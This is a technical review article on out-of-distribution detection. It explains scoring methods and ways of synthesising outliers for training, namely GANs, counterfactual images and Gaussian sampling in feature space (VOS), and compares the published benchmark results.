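# Synthesizing outliers in feature space and with generative models for out-of-distribution detection

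## What is out-of-distribution detection, and why invent outliers for it?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike those a machine-learning model was trained on, so that the model can abstain on them. It is needed because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, even when the input belongs to none of them. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) shows an object detector for driving scenes that labels a helicopter as a familiar kind of object with high confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits, when given random pixels, assigned its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

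One remedy is to train the classifier on examples of what it should reject. Researchers can collect these examples or generate them, and generated examples are called synthetic outliers.

Neighbouring fields study much the same problem under other names, and their methods overlap heavily. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) separates them mainly by their training data. Novelty detection trains on a single normal class, open-set recognition trains on several classes of a dataset and holds out the rest for testing, and anomaly detection trains on data that may contain some abnormal examples.

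### A score and a threshold

Inputs from the distribution and the classes that the model trained on are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) defines an input x as OOD when the training distribution's density at x is below some small value ε. Nobody knows that density for photographs, so image researchers usually use labels instead. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts an image as OOD if its true class is not one of the classifier's classes. A blurred photograph of a dog is therefore still ID for a classifier that has a dog class, even if it looks unlike every training image.

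A detector reduces each input to one number, the score, and compares it with a threshold. The classifier answers as usual if the score falls on the ID side of the threshold and abstains otherwise. Researchers typically set the threshold so that 95% of held-out ID inputs pass, which requires no OOD examples.

Two common scores come straight from the classifier's outputs, the numbers (also called logits) that its last layer computes, one for each class. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each output and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The maximum softmax probability, Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, is the largest of the resulting probabilities. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced for this purpose, uses the sum itself. With outputs $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$ for K classes,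 it is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

and a lower value means a more familiar input.

Suppose a three-class classifier outputs (8, 1, 0) for an image. The exponentials are about 2981, 2.7 and 1, which sum to about 2985. The top probability is 2981/2985, or about 0.999, and the energy is −log 2985, or about −8.0. Now suppose the classifier outputs (1, 1, 0) for a second image. The top probability drops to about 0.42 and the energy rises to about −1.9, so the second image looks less familiar by either score.

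Adding the same amount to every output changes the energy but not the softmax probabilities, which depend only on the differences between outputs. Outputs of (11, 4, 3) give the same probabilities as (8, 1, 0), but the energy falls to −11.0. Liu and colleagues show how this can matter with two real images. One came from CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs in ten classes on which their network had trained, and the other from SVHN, a set of house numbers. The top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

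Both scores are post-hoc detectors that work on an already trained classifier without changing it. Other post-hoc detectors use the features, the vector that the network computes just before its last layer. As *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes, early versions modelled the features as a mixture of Gaussians and measured the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the data spread in each direction. A later one uses the k-NN distance, the distance from a point to its k-th nearest training point. A large k-NN distance suggests low density, and using it doesn't require assuming that the features follow a distribution of any particular shape.

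### Measuring a detector

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector reaches 100%.

Both depend heavily on which OOD inputs the test contains. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, while far-OOD inputs are clearly different. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark for CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images are photographs of other objects, and the far-OOD images are digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes of photographs, they grouped the test sets by how difficult they were for detectors, because similarity of meaning was too ambiguous. On ImageNet-1K, the maximum softmax probability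 reached an AUROC of 85.2% on the far group and 76.0% on the near group. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, argue that the field has focused on far-OOD tests for too long, since an animal classifier is more likely to fail seriously on an unseen breed of animal than on an industrial object.

By these measures, the energy score is a smaller advance than it first seemed. Liu and colleagues reported in 2020 that it cut the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 over six test sets from 51.0% with the softmax score to 33.0%. In Zhang and colleagues' later comparison, the two scores were close on CIFAR-10, with near-OOD AUROCs of 88.0% for softmax and 87.6% for energy, and far-OOD AUROCs of 90.7% and 91.2%. No post-hoc detector was best on every benchmark. The k-NN distance had the best near-OOD AUROC of the twenty post-hoc detectors on CIFAR-10, at 90.6%, but did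 worse than plain softmax on ImageNet-1K.

Estimating the density directly can fail badly, even though it seems more principled. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) trained a density model on CIFAR-10 that assigned higher probability to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images. Its AUROC for distinguishing the two was 15.8%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

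### Why a network is confident far from its data

The usual training objective counts errors only on ID examples. It rewards high confidence on those examples and leaves the network's behaviour on other inputs to be determined by its architecture.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common architecture, the ReLU network, becomes overconfident far from its training data. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of such units divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. For almost any input x, the scaled point αx stays in a single region once α is large enough, and there the output for class k is $\alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$,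 where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The class with the largest $\langle v_k, x \rangle$ then exceeds the others by a margin that grows linearly with α, so its softmax probability tends to 1. The proof requires only that no two classes share the same $v_k$ in that region.

The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have an upper limit, but measurements suggest that the problem still occurs. Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images until their CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% confidence, then clipped the pixel values to the valid range. The network still gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of the clipped images. Hein and colleagues concluded that the problem is inherent in the architecture, so adjusting the softmax probabilities afterwards cannot fix it, and only a different architecture would remove it completely. Training can still greatly reduce the problem on images.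 When they trained the network to give low confidence on noise images altered to raise its confidence as much as possible, the share of clipped images that received more than 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4%.

### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues' method, also changes the training. It trains a classifier to be unsure on a set of auxiliary outliers while it learns its normal task. Writing $p_k(x)$ for the softmax probability of class k, the training minimises

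$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on ID examples x with labels y. The second is computed on the auxiliary outliers x′ and is smallest when the classifier gives each of the K classes probability 1/K. Hendrycks and colleagues set the weight λ, which balances the two terms, to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text.

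They fine-tuned trained classifiers this way and tested them on kinds of outlier absent from the auxiliary set. With maximum softmax probability as the score, average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10, and from 82.1% to 99.3% for a classifier of written questions. (Their FPR95 reverses the definition above. It is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. AUROC is the same either way.) A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers even became better at rejecting emojis.

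The same idea works with energy in place of the uniform target. Liu and colleagues penalised ID examples whose energy was too high and outliers whose energy was too low. This reduced the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for the original loss.

The variety of outliers matters a good deal. A CIFAR-10 classifier improved markedly when the number of outlier classes rose from ten to thirty, but barely improved after fifty. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, outlier exposure helped less at larger scale. It raised near-OOD AUROC from 88.0% to 94.8% with CIFAR-10 as the known data, but by only 1.5 points with a 200-class subset of ImageNet, where far-OOD AUROC fell by about one point. Part of the CIFAR-10 gain may also have arisen because the auxiliary outliers and one of the two near-OOD test sets both came from ImageNet.

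### The trouble with collecting outliers

Hendrycks et al. and Liu et al. both took their outliers for CIFAR from 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset collected automatically from the web. Its creators withdrew it in 2020 because it contained offensive images and derogatory category names. They explained in a statement, reproduced by The Next Web (2020), that the dataset was too large and its images too small for manual inspection to guarantee a clean version.

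The outliers must also be cleaned of images that belong to the known classes. If pictures of dogs slip into the outliers for a classifier that has a dog class, training pushes it to be unsure about dogs. *VOS* (2022), which introduced sampling outliers in feature space, cites this cleaning as one reason to generate outliers instead. For the CIFAR benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues started with 800 ImageNet classes and had to discard 203 that were too closely related to CIFAR's.

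The outliers used for training must also not overlap with those in the test. Otherwise, a model can memorise the signatures of the test datasets and get an inflated AUROC, as *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out. Zhang and colleagues provided no outlier training set for ImageNet-1K, partly because images without such overlap were hard to find.

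The work is demanding even for test sets, which are far smaller. *In or Out?* (2023) found that most of the OOD test sets then in use for ImageNet-1K contained objects from its thousand classes, so detectors were penalised for correct answers. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports that the makers of two cleaner sets inspected every image, but that these images come from outside ImageNet-1K's own pipeline and may differ in appearance as well as in class. A detector can exploit the difference in appearance without recognising anything unfamiliar about the object.

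In some fields, few outliers are available to collect. Hofmann and colleagues cite detecting defects in industrial machines from their sound. Recordings of healthy machines are plentiful, but defects are rare, and a varied set of them is hard to assemble. Translation from a less widely spoken language poses a similar difficulty.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) had already raised a more basic objection, arguing that the possible OOD examples are endless, which makes training on them intractable. This objection applies to generated outliers as much as to collected ones. A generator gives some control over where the examples fall, but in 2018 Hendrycks and colleagues still got better detection from real images than from generated ones.

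### What a synthesis method has to settle

Outliers can be generated in input space or in feature space. An outlier in input space is an actual image or sentence, so a person can look at it and it can go through the whole network like any other example. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) inserts synthetic objects into street photographs. An outlier in feature space, called a virtual outlier, is only a vector, with no corresponding image or text. Sampling a vector is much simpler than composing a believable picture, but the result is only as useful as the features are. Karzanov and Detyniecki warn that if the feature space separates normal from abnormal poorly, virtual outliers may overlap with normal examples or land in irrelevant regions.

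The distance from the training data also matters. Outliers that lie too far away are so easy to reject that the classifier learns little from them about hard cases. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be unsure on noise images, and its average confidence on noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest value possible with ten classes. Its average confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with a hundred other classes, barely changed, going from 0.764 to 0.761. If outliers lie too close, the classifier cannot separate them from ID examples, and some may belong to a known class, an error known as mistaken OOD generation. Even within those limits, harder outliers are not always better. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, detection improved on the hardest anomalies but got slightly worse on crude ones such as noise.

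The remaining decision is which generator to use. The simplest options are a probability distribution fitted to the features, or a rule for cutting up and mixing training examples. Another is a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce examples that a second cannot distinguish from real ones. The generator can also be a large pre-trained model, either a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, or a language model, which writes text. The simpler generators can work from the ID data alone, and their outputs are in some sense extrapolations from it. A large pre-trained model can depict a helicopter for a detector trained only on road traffic, but this depends on the model having been trained on helicopter pictures that other people collected.

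## How can a generative adversarial network make outliers?

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator G turns a vector of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training set. With x standing for training images, the two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1 - D(G(z)))\big]$$

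The discriminator learns to separate real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. If training works perfectly, the generator reproduces the training distribution, so its samples are not outliers. Researchers have therefore changed the generator's objective, searched its possible outputs for unusual ones, or used only the discriminator.

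### Aiming for the edge of the data

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, changed the objective. Their classifier minimises what they call the confidence loss, in which x′ stands for an outlier:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p(x'))\big]$$

The KL divergence measures how far the classifier's probabilities p(x′) are from the uniform distribution U. Outlier exposure used the same penalty a year later, apart from a constant, log K.

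Lee and colleagues concluded from a two-dimensional experiment that the outliers should lie close to the data. They drew two classes of points from two Gaussians and trained a small network with 100 outliers drawn from a square box of side 100. The network remained confident in large regions near the two classes where there was no data. When they drew the 100 outliers from a box of side 40 instead, the network was confident only on the classes themselves and unsure everywhere else, even in the part of the large box that had contained no outliers. The smaller box holds about one outlier per 16 square units, compared with one per 100 in the larger. Lee and colleagues expected the larger box to work too with enough outliers, but the number needed could be impossibly large in a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixels.

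To produce outliers near the data, they gave the generator a loss with two terms:

$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p(G(z)))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log(1 - D(G(z)))\big]$$

The KL term is small where the classifier is unsure, so minimizing it moves samples away from the middle of any class. The adversarial term, which comes from the ordinary GAN, is small where the discriminator rates a sample as real, so minimizing it moves samples towards the data. Both terms can be fairly small for a sample at the edge of the data.

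Whether the edge actually wins depends on β. Suppose there are two classes and three places where the generator could put a sample. In the middle of a class, the classifier's top probability is 0.99 and the discriminator outputs 0.5. At the edge, the numbers are 0.6 and 0.3. Far away, they are 0.5 and 0.01. The generator's loss at each place is then:

| β | Middle of a class | Edge | Far away |
|---|---|---|---|
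| 0.1 | **−0.53** | −0.35 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 0.92 | **−0.34** | −0.01 |
| 20 | 31.6 | 0.05 | **−0.01** |

With a small β, the generator does best by imitating the training data, and the classifier then learns to make uncertain predictions on its own classes. With a large β, the generator does best by producing samples that are easy to reject. Only values in between produce outliers at the edge of the training data, and the method provides no way to identify those values in advance.

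The classifier and the GAN train together in a repeating cycle of three updates. The first trains the discriminator to separate training images from generated ones. The second lowers the generator's two-term loss, using the current classifier and discriminator. The third lowers the classifier's confidence loss, with fresh generated images as the outliers. Lee and colleagues wrote that this procedure is guaranteed to converge because it steadily lowers the objective. But the discriminator's update raises the objective, so the argument doesn't hold.

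### The original results

Lee and colleagues tested the method with a 13-layer VGGNet, a standard image classifier at the time. They measured the share of outliers that the detector rejects when 95% of ID images pass, which is 100% minus FPR95. When the outliers were scene photographs from the LSUN dataset, this share rose from 14.0% to 39.1% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and from 46.3% to 98.9% for a classifier of SVHN's house numbers. Classification accuracy hardly changed for SVHN and rose by about one point for CIFAR-10.

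The SVHN result is nearly perfect, but house numbers look unlike almost everything else. The CIFAR-10 classifier still accepted about 61% of the scenes, although it did much better than the same network trained with real house numbers as outliers. The generator trained only on ID images, but the test outliers influenced the result because Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from each outlier dataset to choose β and other settings. They also reported the best test result for each method.

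They also tried an optional term that penalises generated images for resembling one another. On CIFAR-10, it raised detection of LSUN scenes to 49.1% but lowered detection of house numbers from 25.4% to 13.2%, slightly below the plain classifier's 13.7%.

### Looking for misplaced confidence

Lee and colleagues' method assumes that uncertainty learned at the edge of the data will spread to everything beyond it. *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (Sricharan and Srivastava, 2018) avoids this assumption by reversing the generator's objective, so that the generator maximises both terms instead of minimising them. It therefore produces samples on which the classifier is confident and which the discriminator easily recognises as generated. The classifier then learns to be unsure on those samples, and the generator has to find another region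 where the classifier is wrongly confident.

The generator is now trained against the classifier, and its goal is aligned with the discriminator's. Nothing in the objective keeps the samples near the data, so they can cover much more of the surrounding space.

On a dataset of handwritten characters, the reversed generator produced clear but incomplete pieces of characters. Lee and colleagues' generator produced what looked like whole characters, which are poor outliers for a classifier of characters. When the test outliers were pictures of clothing, the reversed method did almost as well as a classifier trained with clothing pictures as outliers. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was on average about 12% higher than that of Lee and colleagues' method across three test sets.

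### Counterfactual images

Another approach is to train the generator as usual and search its outputs afterwards. In *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images*, Neal, Olson and colleagues (2018) based their search on the philosopher David Lewis's account of "what if" statements. To judge what would happen if kangaroos had no tails, Lewis imagines a world where they have none but which is otherwise as similar to ours as possible. Neal and colleagues ask what a training image would look like if it belonged to no known class but otherwise changed as little as possible.

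They first train a GAN together with an encoder, a network that turns an image x into a code Enc(x) from which the generator can rebuild it. They also train an ordinary classifier with outputs $f_1, \dots, f_K$. Then they pick a training image and use gradient descent to find a code z that makes the following quantity small:

$$\|z - \mathrm{Enc}(x)\|^2 + \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(G(z))}\Big)$$

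The squared distance term keeps the new image similar to the original. The logarithm is small only when every class output is low, so reducing it raises the energy score. After a fixed number of steps, the generator decodes z into an image. Because the search changes the code and not the pixels, the result is always an image that the generator can produce. Changing the pixels directly could give an adversarial example, an image that looks the same to a person but that the classifier labels differently.

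Neal and colleagues made 6,400 such images, labelled them all as an extra class, "unknown", and trained a new classifier with K + 1 classes. In their main test, they trained on six classes of a dataset and used the other four as outliers. Compared with thresholding the softmax probability, the method raised AUROC from 88.6% to 91.0% on SVHN and from 97.8% to 98.8% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. It helped little on photographs, where detection was already poor. On CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 67.7% to 69.9%, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of 3.8 points over five random choices of the six classes. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, 20 of which were known, it rose from 57.7% to 58.6%. Accuracy on the known classes did not fall in the main test.

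### Do outliers at the edge protect the space beyond it?

Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, challenged both parts of Lee and colleagues' argument: that a classifier trained to be uncertain at the edge of the training data will also be uncertain farther out, and that the GAN generates samples along that edge.

Vernekar and colleagues cite a theorem by Hein and colleagues to argue that making a ReLU network uncertain near the data need not make it uncertain farther away. Such a network avoids extreme confidence far from the data only in directions where two or more classes tie for the fastest-growing output, and training it to be unsure near the data does nothing to produce such ties. Vernekar and colleagues placed outliers close around two Gaussian classes in two dimensions, tested the network over a box of side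 100, and found it highly confident about many distant points. Lee and colleagues saw no such problem in a box of side 40, perhaps because their outliers were spread over the whole space around the classes.

Vernekar and colleagues recommend adding a "reject" class for the outliers. The network may still become extremely confident far from the training data, but this is harmless if the reject class's score grows fastest there. In their experiment, the network with a reject class correctly rejected the distant points, but they say they cannot guarantee this in general. When they scattered outliers over the entire box, both approaches worked.

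Vernekar and colleagues objected to how Lee and colleagues had demonstrated the GAN. The modified generator placed its samples around the edges of two Gaussian classes, but the classifier guiding it had already trained on outliers drawn from a box around the data. That training had supplied roughly the information the generator was supposed to discover. When Vernekar and colleagues repeated the experiment without those outliers, the generator covered only part of the edge and its samples lacked variety, even after much tuning. They reasoned that the loss rewards each sample for being at the edge but doesn't reward the samples as a group for covering all of it.

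Later the same year, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, replaced the GAN with a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of networks, one of which compresses an image into a short code while the other, the decoder, rebuilds the image from it. The method assumes that the images of each class lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, and it leaves that surface in two ways:

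- It adds to a training image a small random step at right angles to the surface. The derivatives of the decoder show which directions run along the surface, and the step uses the remaining ones. With 784 pixels and codes of 8 numbers, there are 776 of these.
- It stays on the surface but moves to the outskirts of a class. It fits a Gaussian to the codes of that class, finds the Mahalanobis distance from the mean that encloses 95% of the training images, and decodes random codes at exactly that distance.

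A classifier with an added reject class then trains on both kinds of outlier. These are some of the FPR95 figures that Vernekar and colleagues report, in per cent:

| Known images | Test outliers | No outliers in training | Lee and colleagues' GAN | Autoencoder and reject class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Handwritten letters | 28.0 | 31.0 | 1.6 |
| Clothing | Digits | 84.5 | 87.4 | 4.1 |
| Five kinds of clothing | Five other kinds | 73.5 | 55.8 | 19.7 |
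| Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 18.2 | 21.9 | 23.0 |

The improvement is large except on unseen digits, where plain softmax did best. In three of the four rows, training with the GAN's outliers did slightly worse than training without outliers. Vernekar and colleagues take the comparison as evidence that their outliers are more varied than the GAN's. That may well be true, but only one of the two methods has a reject class, and the experiment does not separate the effect of that class from the effect of more varied outliers. All the images were small and greyscale, and they left colour photographs to future work.

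### Keeping the discriminator

*OpenGAN* (Kong and Ramanan, 2021) uses the discriminator as the detector. The discriminator learns to separate training data from the generator's outputs, so its output could serve directly as a score. Earlier attempts at this had performed poorly, probably because the GAN objective trains the generator to imitate ID data. As the generator improves, its outputs look more like ID data, and if it were perfect, the discriminator could not separate the two.

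Their solution is to save the discriminator at many points during training and keep the version that best separates ID data from a small validation set of real outliers. The best version usually came from partway through training. Generated images could not replace the real outliers in the validation set, because how well a discriminator recognised generated images did not correlate with how well it recognised real unknown classes.

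Kong and Ramanan also moved the GAN from pixels to features. Their generator produces feature vectors like those of an already trained classifier, and the discriminator scores feature vectors instead of images. With six CIFAR-10 classes known and four unknown, their method reached an AUROC of 97.3%, compared with the 69.9% that Neal and colleagues had reported. The comparison favors the newer method, because the validation outliers used to pick the discriminator came from the same four classes as the test outliers.

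A harder test used TinyImageNet as the known data, one dataset to choose the discriminator, and others to test it. The feature version averaged 98.4%, with or without real outliers in its training data. A plain two-way classifier trained on features of the real outliers, with no generator, averaged 91.8%. The pixel version was less dependable, with an AUROC of only 55.0% on handwritten digits when CIFAR-10 images were used to choose the discriminator.

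Generated features were not enough to find the pixels of unfamiliar objects in street scenes. Without real outliers in training, the feature version reached 70.9%, slightly below the 72.1% of maximum softmax probability. With real outliers it reached 88.5%, but the plain two-way classifier already reached 86.1%. Kong and Ramanan warn that the method could fail badly if the validation outliers are unrepresentative and nobody has noticed.

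### Later tests of the original method

Lee and colleagues' method became a standard baseline, and its results in later comparisons vary widely. For CIFAR-10, *VOS* reports that the method had an average FPR95 of 37.3% with a WideResNet network and 83.7% with a DenseNet. For object detectors, it was about as good as the energy score used without any training outliers. With test outliers from MS-COCO, its FPR95 was 60.9% for a detector of everyday objects, where the energy score had 56.9%, and 57.0% for a detector trained on driving scenes, where the energy score had 60.1%.

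The GAN method did worst on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet with much larger images than CIFAR's. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports an average FPR95 of 85.4%, compared with 48.1% for the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary classifier. FPR95 ranged from 83.1% to 91.0% across the four test sets. The method also reduced accuracy on the known classes from 87.6% to 79.5%. Both comparisons come from one research group presenting its own competing methods, so it may not have tuned the GAN as carefully as its inventors did. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain by tuning alone.

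Unstable training is the most likely cause, though neither comparison isolates it. Three networks train at once, and each changes the others' objectives. If the generator outperforms the discriminator, its outputs look like ID images and the classifier learns to be less confident on its own classes, which would explain the lost accuracy on ImageNet-100. If the discriminator outperforms the generator, the adversarial term becomes almost flat and gives the generator little gradient towards the data. The generator's loss also depends on the classifier, so replacing a WideResNet with a DenseNet changes the outliers as well as the network that learns from them.

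Generating outliers with a GAN is harder when the images are larger. Lee and colleagues worked with images 32 pixels wide, and Kong and Ramanan had to generate patches of 64 by 64 pixels to train their pixel version on street scenes. *VOS* instead samples outliers directly from the classifier's features, citing the difficulty of optimising a generator in pixel space.

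## How does sampling from a Gaussian model of features work?

Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) describes the features of each known class with a Gaussian distribution, draws random vectors from that distribution, and uses the least likely ones as outliers, so there is no generator to train. *VOS* introduced the method mainly for object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and label it. Each box has its own feature vector, so a detector can accept one object in an image and reject another. In image classification, the whole image is treated as one box.

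### From stored features to an outlier

VOS assumes that the features h(x) of class k follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance Σ. The covariance describes how widely the features spread in each direction. Each class has its own mean, but all classes share one covariance, so the model treats them as clouds of the same shape and size in different places. With $N_k$ stored features for class k and N in total, the estimates are

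$$\hat\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} h(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\big(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_k\big)\big(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_k\big)^\top$$

Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Add the features of the current training examples to a queue for each class, and discard the oldest entries.
2. Recompute the class means and the shared covariance from the queues.
3. For each class, draw 10,000 vectors from its Gaussian and keep the one with the lowest density.
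4. Pass each kept vector v through the network's last layer, which computes class outputs for it just as it would for the features of a real image.
5. Compute the energy of the kept vectors and of the real examples, and update the network with a loss that pushes the two apart.

With the queues, the network doesn't have to process the whole training set at every step. They held 1,000 features per class for a detector of everyday objects, and 300 for a detector of driving scenes, where some classes are rare. Formally, a virtual outlier is a draw whose density falls below a small value ε. But densities in such a high-dimensional space are too tiny to choose a sensible ε, so step 3 ranks the draws instead.

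### The loss on the energy

The loss is the usual one for a classifier with two classes, here ID and outlier:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\log(1+e^{-\phi(E(v))})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log(1+e^{\phi(E(x))})\big]$$

E is the energy score, and φ is a small network that converts the energy into another number. The first term is small when φ(E(v)) is far above zero for the virtual outliers, and the second is small when φ(E(x)) is far below zero for the training examples. Training therefore aims for high energy on outliers and low energy on ID examples. At test time, the detector's score is $1/(1+e^{\phi(E(x))})$, the estimated probability that x is ID. (Before the logistic loss, *VOS* gives a simpler version that counts points on either side of zero energy, with both inequalities the wrong way round. Du repeats the slip.)

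Suppose φ leaves the energy unchanged and there are three classes. A virtual outlier with outputs (8, 1, 0) has an energy of −8.0, so the detector gives it a probability close to 1 of being ID, and the loss is 8.0. With outputs of (1, 1, 0), the loss is 2.0. The loss gets close to zero only when all the outputs are well below zero. At −3 each, for example, it is 0.14. With φ defined this way, the first term equals $\log(1+\sum_k e^{f_k(v)})$, which Neal and colleagues also minimised to find their counterfactual images. They kept the classifier fixed and searched for an image, whereas VOS trains the classifier on vectors it has already sampled.

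The outlier term trains fewer parts of the network than the ID term. In pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.vos*, a library version that borrows from the original code, the queues hold copies of the features, and gradients can't flow through these copies. The outlier term therefore adjusts only the last layer, φ, and some weights in the energy. The earlier layers learn from VOS only through the ID term, so virtual outliers can't directly change how those layers represent unfamiliar objects.

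VOS adds this loss to the detector's ordinary losses with a weight β of 0.1, and only in the last third of training. Such settings were chosen using known images with added speckle noise in place of real outliers. Starting after 2,000 of 18,000 iterations, when the features did not yet separate the classes well, gave an AUROC of 78.6%, compared with 83.4% after 12,000. The weight matters even more. Raising β to 0.5 increased FPR95 to 99.3% and reduced mean average precision (mAP), the standard measure of how well a detector finds and labels known objects, from 48.7 to 36.4.

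The form of the loss also affected detection. Using Liu and colleagues' energy loss, which requires two hand-set thresholds, raised FPR95 on driving scenes from 44.3% to 54.3%. Treating the outliers as an extra "reject" class, as Vernekar and colleagues had recommended for a different kind of outlier, gave 53.0%.

### How far out is the least likely draw?

In many dimensions, a point with low likelihood need not be far from the class. The distances below come from a direct calculation for a standard Gaussian, not from any of the papers. The larger number of dimensions, 512, is the size of the feature vector in ResNet-34, a common image classifier.

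| Distance from the mean | 2 dimensions | 512 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Typical draw | 1.2 | 22.6 |
| Farthest of 1,000 draws | 3.7 | 24.8 |
| Farthest of 10,000 draws | 4.3 | 25.3 |

In two dimensions, the draw that VOS keeps, the farthest of 10,000, is more than three and a half times as far out as a typical one, but in 512 dimensions it is only about 12% farther out. This is because the squared distance is a sum of 512 squared coordinates, each averaging 1, whose random variations largely cancel. The sum is usually within a few dozen of 512, and even the largest of 10,000 sums is only about 640, which corresponds to a distance of about 25. More draws would hardly help, since the farthest of a billion would be at a distance of about 27. The same figures hold for any Gaussian in 512 dimensions if Mahalanobis distance is used.

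If a class really were Gaussian, the virtual outliers would lie barely beyond its own members, since the farthest of 1,000 genuine examples would already be at a distance of 24.8. The last layer would separate the two especially poorly because it reduces each vector to one weighted sum per class. The kept draw points in a random direction, so any such sum varies only about 1.12 times as widely for virtual outliers as for ordinary members. Some of the benefit of VOS may therefore come from the ID term, which lowers the energy of real examples and affects the whole network. The published experiments do not separate the effects of the two terms.

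This makes two-dimensional illustrations of the method misleading. *VOS* shows three Gaussian classes in a plane, where training with virtual outliers leaves the network confident only near the data. In a plane, the kept draws form a ring well clear of each class, and a modest number can surround the class. In 512 dimensions, they lie on a thin shell just outside the bulk of the class, and no practical number could cover that shell. The illustration shows what the loss can do when outliers surround the data, but it doesn't show that they surround the data in a real feature space.

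A second illustration plots real features of the class "person", with the virtual outliers near the edge of the cluster. It uses UMAP, which reduces high-dimensional data to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbouring points together. UMAP does not preserve distances, so the gap between points on the plot is a poor measure of how far apart they are in the original feature space.

When the inventors kept ten outliers per class instead of one, AUROC on the noisy images fell from 83.4% to 74.3%. The tenth-farthest of 10,000 draws is only about 2% closer to the mean than the farthest, so distance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

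### The original results

The main experiments used Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector. One version trained on PASCAL-VOC, which has 20 classes of everyday objects, and another on BDD-100K, which has ten classes from driving scenes. The test outliers came from two other photograph collections, MS-COCO and OpenImages. For image classification, the known data was CIFAR-10, and the results are averages over six outlier datasets. This table compares VOS with the energy score of an ordinarily trained network:

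| Known data | Test outliers | Energy score: FPR95 / AUROC | VOS: FPR95 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | MS-COCO | 56.9 / 83.7 | 47.5 / 88.7 |
| PASCAL-VOC | OpenImages | 58.7 / 83.0 | 51.3 / 85.2 |
| BDD-100K | MS-COCO | 60.1 / 77.5 | 44.3 / 86.9 |
| BDD-100K | OpenImages | 55.0 / 79.6 | 35.5 / 88.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Six datasets | 33.0 / 91.9 | 24.9 / 94.1 |
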